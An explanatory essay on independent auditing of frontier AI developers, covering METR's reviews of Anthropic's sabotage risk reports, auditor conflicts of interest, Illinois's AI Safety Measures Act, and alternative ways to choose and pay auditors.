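METR was more critical in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had concluded that the model could not soon replace an entry-level researcher, mainly because none of the 16 employees it surveyed thought it could do so within three months. METR pointed out that three of them had first called this likely and two had called it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have had good reasons, but METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. Even without pressure, rechecking only the unwelcome answers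 would bias a survey, because mistakes in the other direction would go uncorrected.

METR returned to the subject when it reviewed part of a later Anthropic report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It adds that Anthropic's argument did not account for the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

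METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in both sabotage reviews, but in the second it said its confidence depended partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are useful evidence about the model's risk, but the people who decided to release it did not have that evidence, and the review came too late to serve as a second approval.

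### What METR depended on

Anthropic and METR had a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic could read both reviews before publication. METR changed nothing in the first and, in the second, reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic also had a general veto over publishing the second review, which METR attributed to the process still being a pilot. METR was free to tell the public that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. But a reviewer who knows the company can suppress a review has a reason to soften it.

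METR's list of objections shrank as the two sides talked, from 6 significant and 17 minor issues to 3 and 9 in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop 2 significant and 6 minor issues. The totals alone don't show whether the reports improved or METR conceded, but in 2026 METR listed the issues it had dropped so readers could judge for themselves.

Anthropic did not pay METR for this work. Donations provide most of METR's funding. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office, and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers too, though its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it would accept them from employees who were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

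METR accepts a lot of free use of the companies' models, for its research as well as its evaluations, and Barnes listed this among its conflicting incentives. Access to unreleased models and internal documents matters even more, because METR cannot review a company's risk assessment without it. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could cost them future access. Access can therefore influence an evaluator that takes no fee much as a fee would. Changing who pays would leave this pressure in place unless someone also required developers to give evaluators access.

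Working with several developers at once makes an auditor a little less dependent on any one of them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. A company that withdrew from such an exercise would be conspicuous, and METR could still study the other three.

Most outside testing is shallower than METR's reviews. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that evaluators usually had a few weeks or even days, often with little more access than a paying customer. Each contract was negotiable and confidential, and some developers did not name their evaluators. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's own body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each developer to decide when to use them.

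### The Illinois audit law

Illinois has taken part of that decision away from developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. California and New York already had safety laws for large developers, but Illinois was the first state to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The other two states only require developers to describe how they use third parties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

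The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The rule covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the audit's results.

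The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on site and take no notes. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and disclose the audit staff's conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, so it could not veto the report as Anthropic could have vetoed METR's.

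The report must also assess the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff who carry out the developer's safety rules. A thorough auditor would ask whether a safety officer had ever refused a release, and what happened afterward.

However, the developer writes most of the rules that the auditor checks. The act requires a safety framework that covers ten subjects, such as how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, but sets no maximum level of risk. A developer could therefore receive a clean report by following a weak framework.

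While the bill was in the legislature, John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, said he saw nothing in it to stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then added qualifications, and the final act requires auditors to have competence and experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. A representative of the industry group TechNet still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". That fairly describes judging whether safety staff have enough power, but is less accurate about checking whether a company ran the tests it promised.

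### Would Andersen have qualified?

Andersen's audit of Enron would apparently have met both of the Illinois act's financial conditions. Accounting rules barred Andersen from owning Enron shares or charging a fee that depended on its opinion, and neither of the main inquiries found that it had done either. But Andersen might have lost the next year's fee if it gave an unwelcome opinion. An AI developer's auditor could face the same risk under the Illinois act, which lets a developer hire a different auditor every year without giving a reason.

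It is less clear whether the act would bar the kind of consulting work that Andersen did for Enron. The act's audit rule does not mention consulting, and its definitions do not cover "financial interest". Accountants normally use that term for shares, loans and similar stakes, which would leave consulting legal. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reads the rule as forbidding any financial interest other than payment for the service. A court that agreed might treat a large consulting contract as a violation. The act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which might include some of the accountants' independence rules, but it does not specify which ones.

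The audit rule also doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer, so a firm with a single client could qualify. Anthropic's own policy is slightly stricter, since it excludes reviewers that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

These gaps matter because developers may use auditors they already do business with. In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supported the bill, said people broadly expected that developers could use the Big Four accounting firms. Those firms also sell consulting and have commercial ties to developers. PwC, for example, agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise to other businesses. It is unclear whether Illinois would count a deal like that as a financial interest.

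### Stricter rules for independence

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes rules that would fill most of these gaps. Several of its authors work for organisations that test AI models or insure against their failures. These organisations would gain from compulsory audits, although strict independence rules would also restrict them.

The paper describes four levels of assurance. Auditors at higher levels see more, trust the company less and must be more independent. The paper calls its own cost estimates very uncertain.

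| Level | What the auditor does | Independence rules | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests one system for weeks or a few months and largely trusts the company's statements | Standard disclosure of conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Gathers direct evidence for months and repeats some of the company's tests | Cooling-off periods, revenue from several sources, published terms | $1 million or more |
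| 3 | Monitors the company for years and may examine anything | Payment from someone other than the company | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Checks continuously for deliberate deception | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

These sums are small for the companies concerned. Even a $1 million audit would cost the smallest developer covered by the Illinois act no more than 0.2% of its revenue.

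Payment from a source other than the developer becomes a firm requirement only at level 3, which was not yet feasible when the paper came out. Yet a level 1 auditor relies more on its own judgement and on the company's word, which leaves more room for the unconscious bias that Moore and his colleagues measured. The paper recognises part of this problem. It says that banning payment by results is not enough, because an auditor may still think that future work depends on a favourable report, and it calls for progress on other ways of paying by the end of 2026. The year's two main steps towards compulsory audits, the Illinois act and the Accord, both let developers pay their auditors.

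The paper would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. Other members of the team would only have to disclose theirs, because many of the field's experts hold such shares and a complete ban might leave too few people. Former employees of private companies also can't always sell at short notice. But a specialist with $5 million of a developer's shares could do most of the technical work under a lead auditor who owned none. The SEC's stricter ban covers the whole audit team.

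Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. Frontier AI has too few clients for an auditor to meet that limit easily. An auditor that worked only for the six companies that signed the Accord would earn at least 16.7% of its revenue from one of them, however evenly it spread its work. The paper suggests that the limit might have to be higher, or that auditors could also serve smaller AI companies.

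A Big Four firm, by contrast, could easily meet any such limit even if the partners who ran its AI practice had only two or three important clients. Andersen would have met it despite its Houston office's dependence on Enron. The limit would need to apply to partners and offices as well as to the whole firm.

The paper recommends strict boundaries between audits and other services, such as consulting. This is the rule that would most clearly have changed Andersen's position, since its staff advised on the Raptors and then approved them. The rule would have significant drawbacks in a field with so few experts.

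Evaluators have started to adopt some of these ideas. In December 2025 METR, the research institute RAND, Brundage's organisation AVERI and five others founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a client. Brundage and his colleagues also cite it in support of two other principles: payment should not depend on results, and evaluators should choose their own methods. If all evaluators insist on the same terms, a developer will find it harder to find a more compliant one. But no equivalent of the PCAOB inspects AI evaluators, and METR still accepted Anthropic's veto three months after helping to found the forum.

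### Who should choose, pay and dismiss the auditor

An appendix to the same paper lists several alternatives to having the developer pay the auditor, including insurers, levies, funds run by a regulator and fees from business customers. It recommends none of them because there is little evidence on how well they work. The main proposals also differ in who selects the auditor and who can dismiss it, which matters at least as much as who pays.

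| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Pooled levy | Independent fund | All developers, through the fund | Fund |
| Licensed private verifiers | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Developer, or the government by withdrawing the licence |
| Mandatory insurance | Insurer | Insurer, out of premiums | Insurer, though the developer can change insurers |
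| Government evaluators | Government | Taxpayers | Government, or legislators through the budget |

#### A pooled levy

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million per company, into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would rotate to a different company after a set period and could report interference through a protected channel.

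This proposal has the best evidence because, like the successful reform in Gujarat, it would stop the audited party from choosing and paying its auditor. It would also be easy to afford, since by the paper's estimates a single company's smallest contribution would cover several level 2 audits or probably a year of auditing at level 3.

The main objection to the fund is that all its contributors share an interest in lenient assessments. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start it, but members of a voluntary fund could stop paying if they disliked the assessments. A compulsory levy like the one that finances the PCAOB would remove that option. The levy would need to count spending on rented computing power, or a developer that owned no data centres could pay very little.

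Gujarat's reform also relied on back-checks, which work better for measurements than for judgements, and it had dozens of audit firms to draw on. If only a handful of evaluators were qualified to audit AI developers, a developer would soon know them all, and assigning them at random would achieve less.

#### Licensed private verifiers

Under another proposal, the government would set safety outcomes and license private organisations to certify that developers achieve them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and to the policy writer Dean Ball. Supporters of the proposal argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to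 improve their methods.

Several governments have considered it:

- The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers.
- California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body.
- Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not protect it completely.

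Licensing gives a verifier more to lose if it is caught giving an improper approval. In the simple model of an auditor with *N* clients, an auditor with five clients is better off refusing an improper approval only if the chance of discovery is above 50%, assuming discovery would drive away half of its other clients. If it would instead lose its licence, and with it all four other clients, the threshold falls to 25%.

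But in most of these plans the developer would still choose and pay the verifier, as AI Frontiers objects, so verifiers could compete by being lenient. The government would have to notice which verifiers were lenient, but the case for private verifiers assumes that governments don't understand the technology well. Connecticut would also find it awkward to withdraw a verifier's licence if it had approved only five. SB 813 would have made the problem worse by giving developers that passed protection from lawsuits, which would have made a lenient verifier more valuable to them and removed one way a bad certificate might be discovered.

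#### Insurers with their own money at risk

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that approves an unsafe model has to pay for the damage, whereas an auditor risks its reputation. The insurer would therefore want an accurate assessment and could charge a careless developer more. Koivula and Tlaie describe a precedent in Germany, where a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865 led more than 20 business owners to found an association that inspected and insured steam boilers. It became the first of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect products ranging from cars to medical devices.

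Boiler accidents were common enough to learn from and small enough to insure, but the worst AI accidents might be too rare and too large. Suppose an insurer can pay at most $1 billion for a disaster that would cost $100 billion. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points would save the insurer $1 million a year on average and the public $100 million. If it costs $5 million a year, the insurer has no financial reason to insist on it, even though the public would gain 20 times that.

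A fault in one widely used model could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once, which insurers try to avoid. Some insurers have asked governments whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies. An insurer pays only for harm for which a court would hold the developer liable, so mandatory insurance would need strong liability laws. Such insurance looks more promising for frequent, moderate losses than for catastrophes.

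#### Government evaluators

A government evaluator has no client to lose, and it can see secret intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks that few private auditors could obtain. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year when Brundage and colleagues wrote their paper, far more than any of the private evaluators they counted. The institute and its American counterpart have both tested Anthropic and OpenAI models before release.

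Public evaluators can become dependent in other ways. Those tests relied on the companies' cooperation, so a government without a legal right of access has the same problem as METR. Elected officials can also change an evaluator's purpose. The governments' International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. In guidance for private evaluators, the renamed International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) lists building trust and supporting "confident adoption" among the reasons for its work. Sound testing serves that goal, but an agency that wants people to adopt a technology may not welcome bad results. Public salaries also didn't prevent FAA managers from overruling their own engineers in Boeing's favor.

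### The shortage of experts

All of these arrangements need people who can tell a good safety test from a bad one. Brundage and his colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred people working on frontier AI safety evaluation. By comparison, the PCAOB has about 800 staff just to oversee the auditors of company accounts.

That may be enough for yearly audits at level 2. If an evaluator costs, for illustration, $250,000 a year to employ, a $1 million audit pays for about four people for a year, and auditing six developers would take 24. At level 3, assuming each audit costs $5 million, it would take 120. Those people could not also advise the developers they audit, and if auditors had to rotate, others would have to be ready to replace them.

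More money would help auditors hire. Barnes has written that what AI companies pay makes it harder for METR to recruit. A levy that raised $10 million from each of the six developers could pay for 240 more evaluators at the same cost per person. But many of the best candidates already work for those developers, so they would own shares in companies they might audit and would have to judge former colleagues. A long cooling-off period would keep them out of the audits they know most about. Brundage and his colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such ties.
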